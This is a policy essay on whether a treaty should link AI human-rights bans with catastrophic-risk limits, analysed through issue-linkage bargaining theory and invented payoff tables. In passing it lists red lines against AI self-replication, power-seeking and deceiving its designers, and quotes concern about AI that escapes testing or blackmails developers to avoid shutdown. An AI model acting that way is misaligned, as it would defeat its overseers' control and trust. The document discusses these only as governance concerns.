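# Human Rights and Catastrophic Risk in One AI Agreement: What Issue Linkage Theory Predicts

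## What it means to put rights bans and catastrophic-risk limits in one agreement

Proposals for international rules on artificial intelligence (AI) include two kinds of prohibition. Some would forbid uses of AI that violate human rights, such as scoring citizens on their conduct or monitoring a whole population. Others aim to prevent disasters, for instance by forbidding systems that copy themselves without permission or help someone build a biological weapon. Governments could put both kinds in one treaty or negotiate them separately. Scholars of international bargaining use the term issue linkage for negotiating two or more issues together, so that agreement on one depends on agreement on the other. Linkage can make possible an agreement that would otherwise fail, but it can also prevent one that would otherwise have succeeded.

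### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a civil-society appeal launched on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. It defines a red line as a prohibition on an AI use or behaviour too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit; The Future Society, which advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Their launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reported more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations as signatories. By mid-2026 the campaign counted over 300 people and 90 organisations. Signatories include Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights; the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton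 and Yoshua Bengio; and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. Governments cannot sign, so no state has committed itself to anything through the Call.

The appeal, a few short paragraphs long, lists engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and "systematic human rights violations" among the dangers of AI, and urges governments to agree on red lines, with enforcement, by the end of 2026. It does not specify them, but the campaign's website gives ten examples of possible red lines, including bans on social scoring and mass surveillance, on systems that replicate or improve themselves without human authorisation, on systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction, and on systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of them. The organisers endorse no fixed list and leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. CoinGeek, a news site,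 noted the same caveat and the surveillance example in its coverage of the launch, so the campaign combined rights bans with catastrophic-risk limits from the start.

Putting rights bans and catastrophic-risk limits in one agreement was also a choice. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) had published in March 2024, is much narrower. Its five red lines are self-replication or self-improvement without human approval, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, damaging autonomous cyberattacks, and deception of a system's own designers or regulators. It does not include social scoring or surveillance.

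### What governments had done by late November 2026

How far governments fell short of the Call depends on which of the campaign's standards one applies. In the appeal, the campaign asks for working red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms". *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer on the OECD's AI website, describes this as a request for a "political agreement", which normally means a public commitment without the force of a treaty. The campaign's timetable is less demanding still. It suggests that by the end of 2026 states could initiate a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or an alliance of willing states could launch talks on a binding treaty with a joint ministerial statement.

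The nearest approach to such an agreement came on 21 September 2026, when the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint statement with 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) urges companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also invites UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set and verify standards. It contains no red line and does not mention human rights, though it says that AI must comply with international law. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the statement is not binding and sets no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories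 at launch.

Three days later, two of the Call's three organisers, CeSIA and The Future Society, responded jointly with a partner group in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). They welcomed the leaders' text, recalled the end-2026 deadline and asked governments to open negotiations "now", which implies that none were under way. Their demands had narrowed since the Call. The opening paragraph still mentions human rights violations, but the demands concern a limit on recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself), legal liability, independent auditors and crisis management. The organisers say the list is not exhaustive, and they argue that self-improving AI would outpace every attempt to deal with the other risks. The statement therefore doesn't show that they have abandoned the rights agenda, though it does suggest which items the group puts first when time is short.

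On 9 November the French presidency announced a declaration by governments and seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, on independent evaluation and incident reporting. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the communiqué included no timetable or sanctions. The United States and China had meanwhile apparently agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, as Lee and Hedlin describe in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. The agreement that the Call had asked for still did not exist on 24 November. That day, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, which put the UN's target in late 2027.

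### Rights provisions, catastrophic-risk provisions and development provisions

The campaign sorts its examples by whether they restrict what people do with AI ("uses") or what a system can do ("behaviours"), but the reason for a prohibition matters more to a negotiator. A rights provision is a treaty term that bans or limits an AI use because it violates human rights. The clearest example is the ban on social scoring and mass surveillance. A mass surveillance network violates rights even when it works exactly as its owners intend. A catastrophic-risk provision is a treaty term meant to prevent AI from causing mass casualties or escaping human control. The campaign's limits on self-replication, weapons of mass destruction and shutdown are catastrophic-risk provisions. So is its ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, although the website lists that ban under "uses".

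Hardly any government wants a system that it cannot switch off, but some governments want mass surveillance and already practise it. The organisers argue that red lines are feasible because even rival states share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders. That is a good argument for the catastrophic-risk examples, but it gives little support to a surveillance ban, because a state can surveil its own population without any loss to its neighbours. As separate support for the surveillance ban, the website cites a 2021 recommendation calling for one, which was adopted by all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency. Because the recommendation is not binding, the vote is evidence that states will endorse the principle when doing so does not bind them. It does not show what they would accept in a treaty with inspectors.

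Many governments instead come to AI talks seeking access to the technology, or the means to build and test it themselves. A treaty term that gives poorer states access to AI, computing power, training or money is a development provision. Guterres proposed one at a summit in Barbados in November 2026, a Global AI Capacity Development Fund that would let countries test systems under local conditions, according to UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules*. Local testing meets a practical need, since models perform worse, and may be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean Creoles, according to a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI who spoke at the summit. At the General Assembly in September, the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, focused on the unequal spread of AI's benefits while much of the debate was about control, according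 to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Even the narrow statement by IDAIS promises broad access to the benefits of AI, and in their September call, the leaders asked that countries in every region have scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. Development provisions combine easily with either of the other kinds, which makes them the obvious thing to offer in a bargain.

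Some prohibitions can be both rights bans and limits on catastrophic risk. For example, the campaign would ban autonomous weapons where they kill a human "without meaningful human control and clear human accountability". The rights objection is that a machine ends a person's life and nobody has made the decision or can answer for it. This applies even to a single drone that hits precisely the person it was built to hit. The catastrophic-risk objection is that such weapons behave unpredictably, as the International Committee of the Red Cross stressed in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), and that large numbers of them could kill on a scale that no commander ordered. The two objections lead to different treaty language. A government that holds the rights objection will want to forbid any use of these weapons against people, which is the Red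 Cross's own position. A government concerned only about catastrophe might tolerate accurate weapons in small numbers and insist on a reliable way to recall them. A government can therefore support "a ban on autonomous weapons" and still reject the version another government wants.

### The vocabulary of a negotiation

Suppose four people share a flat. Ana wants quiet after eleven at night. Ben wants a cleaning rota. Chloe goes to bed at ten and keeps her own room tidy. Dev plays the drums, mostly at midnight, and does not mind a dirty kitchen.

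Ana's offer to back the rota if Ben backs quiet hours is an example of issue linkage. If they write both rules on one sheet and anyone who signs must accept both, the sheet is a package deal. Each flatmate compares it with the no-agreement outcome, which is what they get if the talks fail. Dev is comfortable without an agreement because he can keep drumming, so he will sign only if the package leaves him at least as well off, perhaps because it lets him use Ben's garage.

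Participation is the number of flatmates who sign the sheet, and depth is how much it makes them change what they would otherwise do. Chloe's signature under the quiet hours adds to participation but not to depth, since she was asleep anyway. Dev's signature would add a lot of depth. He is also essential, because quiet hours among the other three achieve nothing while he plays. Similarly, a state is essential to a treaty provision if the provision cannot achieve its purpose without that state, however many others join. For limits on the most powerful AI models, the United States and China are the obvious candidates.

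To win Dev over, Ben might change "clean every Saturday" to "clean when time allows". This is dilution, which means weakening a provision during negotiation by making its wording vaguer, adding exemptions or removing its binding force. Dev has the most bargaining power if the flat has a consensus rule, under which a text passes only if nobody objects. The UN talks on autonomous weapons use this rule. *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that in November 2026 nearly 100 states that wanted binding rules quickly had to settle for two more years of discussion.

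### Listing two topics and linking them

An agreement links its provisions on surveillance and self-replication if a state that refuses either one loses the benefit of both. If a state can accept one, refuse the other, and still join and enjoy whatever the agreement offers, the two topics are only listed in the same document.

By this test, the Global Call is a list. Its organisers say that a future treaty should have clear prohibitions, a means of verification and an independent oversight body, but they do not say whether a state could accept the ban on self-replication without accepting the ban on mass surveillance. The leaders' call of September 2026 is also a list. A government that endorses it endorses both testing and wider access to expertise, but the call does not make laboratory testing a condition of funding for training, or funding a condition of testing.

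The 2024 IDAIS statement has narrower red lines, but it links trade to AI safety. Its signatories propose that a country should have access to global markets only if an international audit finds that its domestic AI rules meet the agreed standard. A state that wants the trade must therefore accept the safety rules. How many issues an agreement covers is thus separate from whether it links them. Linkage does not require a single text either, since two governments can sign two treaties at the same time, each on condition that the other enters into force.

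Several forms fall between the bare list and the strict package. A treaty may allow reservations, which let a state join but exempt itself from a particular term. Or governments may adopt a framework convention, a form that the explainer on the OECD's site mentions, and add protocols on particular subjects that each state can join or decline. A framework convention with one protocol on surveillance and another on self-replication would look like a single agreement on AI, but each government could join one protocol without the other, so linkage would lose much of its bargaining force.

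### Two predictions

Supporters of a combined agreement predict that more governments would sign it. A government with no frontier laboratory may regard runaway AI as other countries' problem and still sign a treaty that also protects its citizens from surveillance or brings it computing power. Supporters also expect a combined treaty to have more legitimacy, since many people would see one that covered only the fears of AI scientists as serving those scientists' countries. The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other retired leaders, say that AI safety "must be broadened" to include social, political and economic effects. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has moved towards a similar position from the rights side. In September 2026 he called for international red lines and warned of existential risk, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for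 international red lines on AI*.

Not every rights advocate wants a treaty. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, objected to the leaders' call, as cash.ch reports in *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He argued that a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on, and that governments could enforce existing law against them today. Adding rights provisions to a treaty would not obviously answer his objection.

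The rival prediction is that bundling reduces the whole agreement to its least demanding content. Each added provision gives some government a new reason to stay out, or to demand softer wording before it will sign. Under a consensus rule, those demands can weaken provisions the government would have accepted as well as the one it dislikes. The Call's organisers describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree, and mean this as a recommendation. A sceptic would answer that states will agree on less as more red lines are added.

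The campaign's history fits either prediction. Its broad text drew an unusually wide range of signatories but obliged them to do nothing, so it had high participation and no depth. The organisers also report that the same six subjects came up at every workshop they held with diplomats and experts: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and the safety of children. Social scoring and mass surveillance are not on the list. The organisers' summary does not show whether the clearest rights provisions drop out once officials are in the room or whether the people who came to those workshops just had other interests.

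Which prediction holds depends on four questions. The first is whether rights provisions bring in governments, especially in the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific), that would stay out of a treaty on catastrophe alone. The second is which governments the provisions drive away, since losing an essential state matters more than the total number lost. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted by Xinhua. That objection applies to a narrow treaty as much as to a broad one, so American absence from a combined agreement would not by itself show that the rights provisions were to blame. The third question is whether a broader negotiation would leave the prohibitions intact or weaken them. The fourth is whether signatories would comply with the provisions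 they accepted in exchange for the ones they wanted.

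## How linking issues can create or block an agreement

Both predictions about a combined treaty rest on the same theory of bargaining. Adding an issue can make a package better than no agreement for one government and worse for another, so whether linkage helps depends on how much each government values each issue.

### Losses that fall on different sides

In a hypothetical example, an inland country wants to use its coastal neighbour's port, and the coastal country wants water from a river that the inland country controls. With invented numbers, each deal would make the country that wants it better off by 5 and the other worse off by 2. Neither deal passes alone, because one side would lose. If the two countries settle both together, each gains 5 and loses 2, for a net gain of 3.

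Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, used the economics of exchange to explain how linkage of this kind lets governments complete more agreements that benefit all of them. They contrasted it with most of the well-known linkage proposals of their time, in which they saw a government trying to use its dominance of one issue, or its power to veto agreement on it, to get its way on another.

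Each country's gains have to cover its losses. If the water were worth only 1 to the coastal country, its total would be −1 and it would keep the port closed. Just and Netanyahu (2000), in *The importance of structure in linking games*, describe this condition as "compensating asymmetry of similar magnitude", meaning that the issues favour different sides by comparable amounts. Their example is the talks between Israelis and Palestinians over shared water. They judged that joint water projects would mostly benefit Israel, and suggested looking for a second issue on which cooperation would strongly favour the Palestinians.

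Just and Netanyahu also found that linking adds less than earlier writers had assumed. They studied pairs of two-player games, chiefly the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. If the players want full cooperation on both issues, linking the games has no advantage over treating the issues separately. Linking helps when one party accepts a loss on one issue to gain more on another. By this reasoning, if the United States and China both gain from a limit on self-replicating AI, they do not need a bargain over surveillance or development to make the limit attractive. A bargain becomes useful when the limit leaves another state worse off and that state's membership matters.

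Linkage can also produce gains when the parties care equally about both issues. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave 2010) models a US president who needs the consent of both Congress and a foreign government to change two policies, such as trade and defence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the foreign government wants both policies at 0, Congress wants both at 1, and the president wants both at 1/2. Trade policy starts at 3/4 and defence policy at 1/4. Congress would veto any cut in the trade figure alone, and the foreign government would veto any rise in the defence figure alone, but both accept a package that moves the two policies to 1/2.

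Congress gains from the package because it prefers two moderate disappointments to a mild one and a severe one. Musgrave measures disappointment as straight-line distance on a plane, which puts the package 0.71 from what Congress wants and existing policy 0.79 away. The foreign government's distances are the same. This source of gain is fragile because it depends on how the two shortfalls are combined. If Congress simply added its shortfall on trade to its shortfall on defence, existing policy and the package would both score 1, and it would have no reason to agree.

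Linking issues creates agreement more dependably when states disagree about which issues matter. McKibben (2008), in *The Effects of Issue Linkage on State Bargaining Strategies*, describes the distribution of gains as more "offsetting" when states differ more in the importance they give each issue. For example, if one state worries mainly about losing control of AI and another mainly wants computing power, each can concede what it cares little about. Gains are not offsetting in this way when two governments both care intensely about surveillance but one supports it and the other opposes it.

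Musgrave's main case is a linkage that one side would rather have avoided. Between 1969 and 1972, President Nixon pressed Japan to restrict its textile exports, and he succeeded by linking the restrictions to the return of Okinawa, a Japanese prefecture under American occupation. Japan evidently preferred both to neither, so the payoffs resemble those in the example of the port and the river. But Japan would presumably have liked Okinawa back without any limit on textiles, and the United States could refuse to discuss that. Exports from Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea posed a similar threat to the American textile industry, but Nixon refused to link trade with security in those cases. Musgrave concludes that a leader's freedom of action may matter more for resisting linkage than for forcing it. A government that wants an AI treaty without rights bans would need similar control over what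 gets discussed.

### Adding and subtracting issues and parties

*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) examines what happens when negotiators change which issues they discuss or who takes part. Adding an issue can create or widen the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal, as adding the river did for the port talks. It can also shrink or eliminate that zone, or benefit one side at the other's expense. Removing an issue can have any of the same effects. If a quarrel over fishing were holding up a deal on the port and the river, the two neighbours could drop fishing and sign the rest.

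Adding parties can work in the same way, as a business example from Sebenius shows. In a version with illustrative numbers, an owner expects a firm to be worth 100 but would sell for 90 because its value is uncertain. The only interested buyer dislikes risk more and will pay at most 80, so no price suits both. If the buyer brings in two equally cautious partners, each of the three carries a third of the risk, and in Sebenius's model the group's total discount for risk falls from 20 to about 7. The group can then offer 93, and a sale becomes possible. States could share the uncertain cost of an inspection agency for AI in the same way, but only if the newcomers want roughly what the existing members want, because a newcomer with its own objections can make agreement impossible again.

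Sebenius warns that complexity may upset such calculations. Each added issue raises the cost of the talks and the amount negotiators need to know, and can reveal unforeseen connections between issues. A delegation equipped to discuss test standards for AI models would need other specialists, and probably the consent of other ministries, to negotiate limits on police surveillance.

### Tactical and substantive linkage

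Some issues belong together for reasons other than bargaining. Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, distinguishes tactical from substantive linkage. In tactical linkage, negotiators tie together subjects that have no intellectual connection, because each side wants something from the other. In substantive linkage, they have come to believe that they cannot deal properly with one problem without also addressing the other. In fragmented linkage, an intermediate form, members of a coalition share a broad aim and link issues to stay together, without agreeing on how the issues affect one another.

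Commodity talks in the 1970s show how hard it can be to tell these types of linkage apart. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, proposed an Integrated Commodity Program that would stabilise the prices of many raw materials through a Common Fund. The political scientist Robert Rothstein, on whose study Haas relied heavily, thought the link between the commodities was essentially tactical, serving only to hold together the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries whose economies differed greatly. Rich and poor countries accepted many of the same economic arguments but disagreed about whether to act on them, because the developing countries gave priority to fairness and the industrial countries gave priority to efficiency. The fund they eventually agreed on differed from the one UNCTAD had used to link the issues.

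In AI too, scientific agreement might not lead to political agreement. Two governments could accept the same findings on how accurately a system recognises faces and still disagree about whether the police should use it. Shared knowledge is more likely to help governments agree on loss of control over AI, because they mostly want the same outcome and are unsure how likely the danger is.

Haas harshly criticized packages that he thought lacked a substantive basis. He called the Law of the Sea negotiations a case of "premature" packaging, a strategy by which weaker states bundled resources "united only by the fact that they are situated on or under the water". The blog post *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011) quotes this judgement and rejects it. A critic of the Global Call for AI Red Lines could similarly object that social scoring and self-replication have nothing in common except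 that both involve AI.

Only some pairs of provisions in a combined AI treaty are linked in substance. A ban on autonomous weapons serves both human rights and safety. Money for testing laboratories in poorer countries also has a substantive link to catastrophic-risk limits, since a state that can test models can report dangerous ones. Free computing power for general use has no such link, so offering it in return for accepting the limits would be a tactical trade. Two provisions are not linked in substance just because both concern AI, so supporters of a combined treaty have to show the connection for each pair.

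The distinction matters even during bargaining. A tactical offer loses its force once the other side can get the same thing elsewhere. If a technology company gave a developing country the computing power it wanted, that country would no longer have a reason to accept limits it disliked. But a state that considers two problems inseparable would still want to settle both.

Rothstein preferred separate agreements to one global arrangement. Governments would tie them together through a shared commitment to meet poorer countries' aspirations reliably, and the Group of 77 could stay united without "infecting every item on the agenda", as Haas put it. Haas thought the separate deals would still have to interlock to compensate countries that saw only disadvantages in a large package, especially the poorest.

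### When an agreement must cover several issues

Conconi and Perroni (2000), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, study "tie-ins", rules that forbid states to sign up to one issue without the other. In their model, countries are connected by trade and by pollution that crosses borders, and without a tie-in they can make separate agreements with different partners on each issue. They found that a tie-in sometimes changes nothing, sometimes makes wide cooperation easier to sustain, and sometimes destabilizes an agreement that would otherwise have held. Their model therefore gives no general reason to favor or oppose package deals.

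Carraro and Marchiori explain in *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations* how linking issues can enlarge one coalition while shrinking another. They start with free-riding, which is enjoying the benefits of an agreement without joining it. A climate treaty provides a public good, because a country that stays out still gets a more stable climate. An agreement to share technology provides something closer to a club good, because members can keep the results from outsiders. If countries must also accept the climate rules to get the technology, some free-riders will join.

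In the model, countries first vote on whether to link the issues, and linking requires unanimity. They then decide which agreements to sign, and finally set their policies. A country stays in the linked agreement as long as membership, counting both issues, leaves it at least as well off as leaving would. If linking works at all, the linked coalition is larger than a climate-only coalition would have been, but it is never larger than a technology-only coalition would have been. Some countries may give up the technology because they do not want the climate duties.

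Another invented example shows when a country would vote for the link. Of ten countries, three would sign a climate treaty by itself, all ten would sign a technology agreement by itself, and seven would sign the linked agreement. Without the link, a country that free-rides on the three climate signatories gets a climate benefit of 4. As one of the seven members of the linked agreement, it would get 6 after subtracting its own costs, a gain of 2. Its technology benefit would fall from 5 to 4 because fewer countries take part, a loss of only 1, so it would vote for the link. If its technology benefit fell to 2 instead, it would lose 3 and vote against the link.

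Carraro and Marchiori's condition is based on this comparison. It is cautious because it assumes that a country supports linking only if its worst result under the link beats its best result without it. The costs of longer talks would make the condition harder to meet, while majority voting or a better way of keeping the technology from outsiders would make it easier.

In an AI treaty, catastrophic-risk limits are the public good, because every country is safer if the leading laboratories do not lose control of their systems, whether or not it has signed. Development provisions can work as the club good, since a fund can restrict its grants to members. Rights bans fit neither role neatly. If a state stops mass surveillance, its own residents benefit, and so do foreign governments that care about those residents, including governments outside the treaty. Members cannot threaten to withhold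 that benefit from a free-rider, as they can with shared technology in the model. Rights bans can still make a treaty more or less attractive to a state.

Carraro and Marchiori also assume that all countries are identical, which removes the main difficulty in the AI case, where one government may want a surveillance ban as much as another fears it. Alberto Alesina and colleagues, whose work Carraro and Marchiori summarise, allow countries to differ and find a trade-off between a coalition's size and its scope. A coalition that cooperates on more issues may attract fewer members. However, their model leaves out free-riding, and reducing it is one of the best reasons for linking issues.

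### The Powell amendment

An opponent of an agreement can also add an issue to defeat it. A leading example, from the political scientist William Riker, is a 1956 vote in the US House of Representatives on an amendment to a bill that would have given federal money for building schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from Harlem, proposed withholding the money wherever schools defied the Supreme Court's ruling against racial segregation. He argued that districts would otherwise build schools in places that made sense only under segregation, as The Harvard Crimson's *The Powell Amendment* explained that March. The House adopted the amendment on 5 July by 225 votes to 192, according to Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 122*, and then rejected the amended bill.

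Three groups of members could produce this result. Northern supporters of school aid liked the amended bill best and the unamended bill second. Many southern Democrats wanted the aid, but preferred no bill to one that penalised segregation. The remaining members opposed federal aid in any form. They voted with the northerners to pass the amendment, then with the southerners to defeat the whole bill. On Riker's account, a majority had wanted school aid, and the amendment split that majority.

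Powell himself was not trying to wreck the bill. Today in Civil Liberties History's *"Powell Amendment" Blocks Federal Education Bill Over Segregation Issue* describes him as the most vigorous advocate of civil rights in Congress in the 1950s, and credits him with repeatedly blocking school aid over segregation until 1965. If anyone was trying to wreck the bill, it was the opponents of aid who voted for his amendment because they expected it to kill the bill. Riker also allowed that these members may have disliked both versions but sincerely found the amended one less bad. The case is better evidence of how wrecking could work than of anyone's intentions, because the recorded votes would look the same under either explanation, and Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers published a different reconstruction of the episode in 1990.

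In theory such an amendment should never succeed, because members who want the bill can foresee the final vote and reject the amendment, even if they like what it would do. *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress* (2003) looks for exceptions where practical political constraints make it hard for members to vote this way. In 1956, one such constraint may have been that a northern congressman who voted against the amendment would have had to explain to Black constituents why he had opposed desegregation. The risk to the bill was known in advance. The Harvard Crimson had predicted four months earlier that the amendment would probably kill school aid, although it expected the bill to die in the Senate.

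Diplomats could be in the same position. A government with a strong record on human rights would find it awkward to oppose a surveillance ban, even to save a treaty on loss of control. A government that wanted no treaty could exploit this by backing the toughest ban and waiting for others to leave the talks. Under a consensus rule it could block the treaty just by objecting, so the manoeuvre would mainly help it avoid blame. A sincere supporter might propose the same wording, so the text would not reveal the sponsor's motive. Asking whether the sponsor would sign the treaty with the ban included would reveal more.

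### An invented example with four parties

The numbers in this example are invented. A and B are states that build frontier AI. C is a bloc of states that promotes human rights, and D is a group of developing countries. The table shows what each party gains or loses from each kind of provision, compared with no agreement.

| Provision | A | B | C | D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Catastrophic-risk limits | 3 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
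| Full-strength rights bans | −1 | −5 | 4 | 0 |
| Development provisions | −1 | −1 | −1 | 4 |

A party joins a package if the party's gains and losses from it add up to zero or more. Negotiators can also weaken the rights bans, for instance by exempting intelligence agencies. Bans at 0.6 of full strength give each party 0.6 of the gain or loss shown in the table.

| Package | A | B | C | D | Who joins |
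|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Limits alone | 3 | 3 | 2 | −1 | A, B, C |
| Limits and full rights bans | 2 | −2 | 6 | −1 | A, C |
| Limits and rights bans at 0.6 | 2.4 | 0 | 4.4 | −1 | A, B, C |
| Limits and development | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | All four |
| Limits, development and rights bans at 0.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 2.6 | 3 | All four |

The limits alone attract everyone except D, which would take on duties and see little direct benefit. Adding the full rights bans turns B's gain of 3 into a loss of 2, and B leaves. If *x* is the strength of the bans, with 1 meaning the full bans, B stays as long as 3 − 5*x* is not negative, so *x* can be at most 0.6. Development provisions bring in D but lower B's gain from 3 to 2, so B then accepts bans only up to 0.4. In this example, the rights bans and the development provisions both reduce B's gain from the limits, so strengthening one leaves less room for the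 other.

If the numbers stood for money, C would lose by paying B to accept stronger bans. Raising the bans from 0.6 to full strength would bring C another 1.6, but C would have to pay B 2 in compensation. Accepting a weaker provision can therefore be sensible even for the party that cares most about it.

The catastrophic-risk limits stay at full strength throughout because B wants them. If negotiators halved them, B would gain only 1.5 from the limits and could tolerate rights bans only up to 0.3. Negotiators dilute the part that a blocking state dislikes, and this does not automatically weaken the rest of the agreement. Underdal's law of the least ambitious program, under which the least enthusiastic party determines how far an agreement goes, can therefore constrain the provisions on surveillance without weakening those on self-replication.

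This result depends on being able to weaken one part of the agreement without affecting another. If the same inspectors enforced both kinds of provision, B might try to restrict their powers in general, which would weaken the limits too. D also dislikes the limits, and might ask for weaker ones if the others badly needed it to join but would not pay for development.

If B loses 2 instead of 5 from the full rights bans, the outcome reverses. B then gains 1 from the limits and the full bans together, while A still gains 2, so both join. Linkage therefore gets A and B, the states that build frontier AI, to accept rights bans they would refuse if C proposed them alone. The agreement could also include the development provisions, because B's total would then be exactly zero and all four parties would sign.

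If B's loss is 5 again but D gains 2 from the full rights bans, D joins the limits and the full bans without any development provisions, since its total is 1. B still refuses the bans at full strength. But D joins if they are at 0.5 or above, and B joins if they are at 0.6 or below, so all four parties join at any strength from 0.5 to 0.6. The bans can be somewhat stronger than when D valued only development, and D no longer needs money to join. Real governments in the Global South could resemble either version of D.

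All these totals measure a package against having no agreement. A and B would both prefer the limits without the rights bans. C can insist on the bans only if it can prevent that narrower agreement or withhold something A and B need, such as a market or chipmaking equipment. C would also have to convince them that it would give up its own gain of 2 from the limits if they refused the bans. If A and B can meet without C, they can leave out the bans, and C's strong feelings about surveillance give it no bargaining power.

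### What the example leaves out

The most serious simplification is that no party's payoff depends on who else joins. The package of limits and full rights bans appears to keep A and C in the agreement, but B may be an essential state. If B's laboratories carried on without limits, A would be restricting its own companies for little extra safety. Its gain of 3 could disappear, and A would then leave too. The example also gives A, B and C no reason to accept the development provisions that would bring D in, since each would lose 1 and get nothing back. They would accept that loss only if D made the limits more effective, perhaps by refusing to host a laboratory that wanted to escape the rules. The example also leaves out free-riding, because a party that stays out gets zero even if the others make the world safer.

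The example also assumes that everyone knows the true numbers. Suppose B would lose only 2 from the full rights bans but says that it would lose 5. If C believes this, it will cut the bans to 0.6, and B will end up with 1.8 instead of 1. B therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and C has a similar reason to pretend that it would reject limits without rights bans. An outside observer who saw C weaken the bans could not tell whether this was necessary to get B's agreement or whether B had exaggerated its losses.

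Finally, the parties in the example lose nothing by negotiating. In practice, broader talks take longer, which delays any safety the limits would bring. Suppose each government expects to lose 0.5 from this delay and takes part only if the package would still leave it no worse off. In the version where D values rights at 2, B would then need the bans to be no stronger than 0.5, while D would need them to be at least 0.75. No strength satisfies both, so the delay blocks an agreement that all four would otherwise have signed.

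## The case for one agreement covering both

The best argument for a combined treaty has four premises. Rights violations and catastrophes both come from unaccountable control over AI, so the same institutions could help prevent both. Each cause has supporters the other lacks. Governments rarely get the chance to write a treaty like this, and anything they leave out may have to wait decades. Finally, people and states are more likely to obey rules they consider fair. Different advocates have made different parts of this argument, and the evidence for some parts is much better than for others.

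### Unaccountable power as a common cause

Volker Türk, the UN rights chief, came close to stating the first premise in a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026, which the UN published as *HRC63* (Türk, 2026). He complained that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over AI, and that the freedom they talked about was little more than the freedom to exploit people's data. He then said he shared industry insiders' fear that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He considered an AI too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. He asked the countries that host AI, and those involved in its supply chains, to agree on red lines, and called for independent verification.

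Türk did not propose a treaty combining a surveillance ban with limits on dangerous systems, or list the red lines he wanted. He condemned digital surveillance in Angola, Myanmar and Serbia in a passage on protest and free expression, and backed a ban on weapons that kill without human involvement in a separate passage on the war in Ukraine. His remarks on who holds power over AI connect these concerns, but supporters of a package have to infer the case for a single agreement themselves. His support for red lines also does not show that governments agree. Stanciuc points out that the Council cannot bind states. Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026) reports that Türk had won his second term in July despite opposition from the United States and Russia. The United States was meanwhile urging other countries to avoid new AI laws, Reuters reported.

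The human rights organisation Global Partners Digital offers a principle that could cover both kinds of harm. Its *Drawing the Line* (2026) argues that red lines would create no new obligations, because human rights law already requires states to restrict practices that are not lawful, necessary and proportionate. Its examples are biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and systems built to manipulate or exploit people. It argues that all of these reduce people to objects of control. People lose their agency when they can no longer exercise control, judgment and responsibility over the technology in front of them. Someone worried about runaway AI could say much the same, but Global Partners Digital does not apply the argument to that risk, and every prohibition on its list is a rights provision.

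Human rights harms and catastrophic risk may also be causally connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI already does to politics and society can make other existential risks worse. For example, a government that used AI to control what its citizens read could more easily hide a laboratory accident. The paper proposes mechanisms like this but does not estimate how likely they are, and describes itself as a first step.

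The claim about shared institutions is easier to test. Gabriel Wang works for AI4NGO, which helps civil-society groups use AI. In *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview with the global civil-society alliance CIVICUS, he backs the treaty design that the Global Call's organisers suggest, in which one body would oversee both prohibited uses and prohibited behaviours. One body could certainly receive complaints and publish findings on both, but inspection is harder to share. Inspectors would check a limit on self-replication by testing models at a few companies, whereas checking a surveillance ban would mean finding out what thousands of police forces were doing, often with much simpler software.

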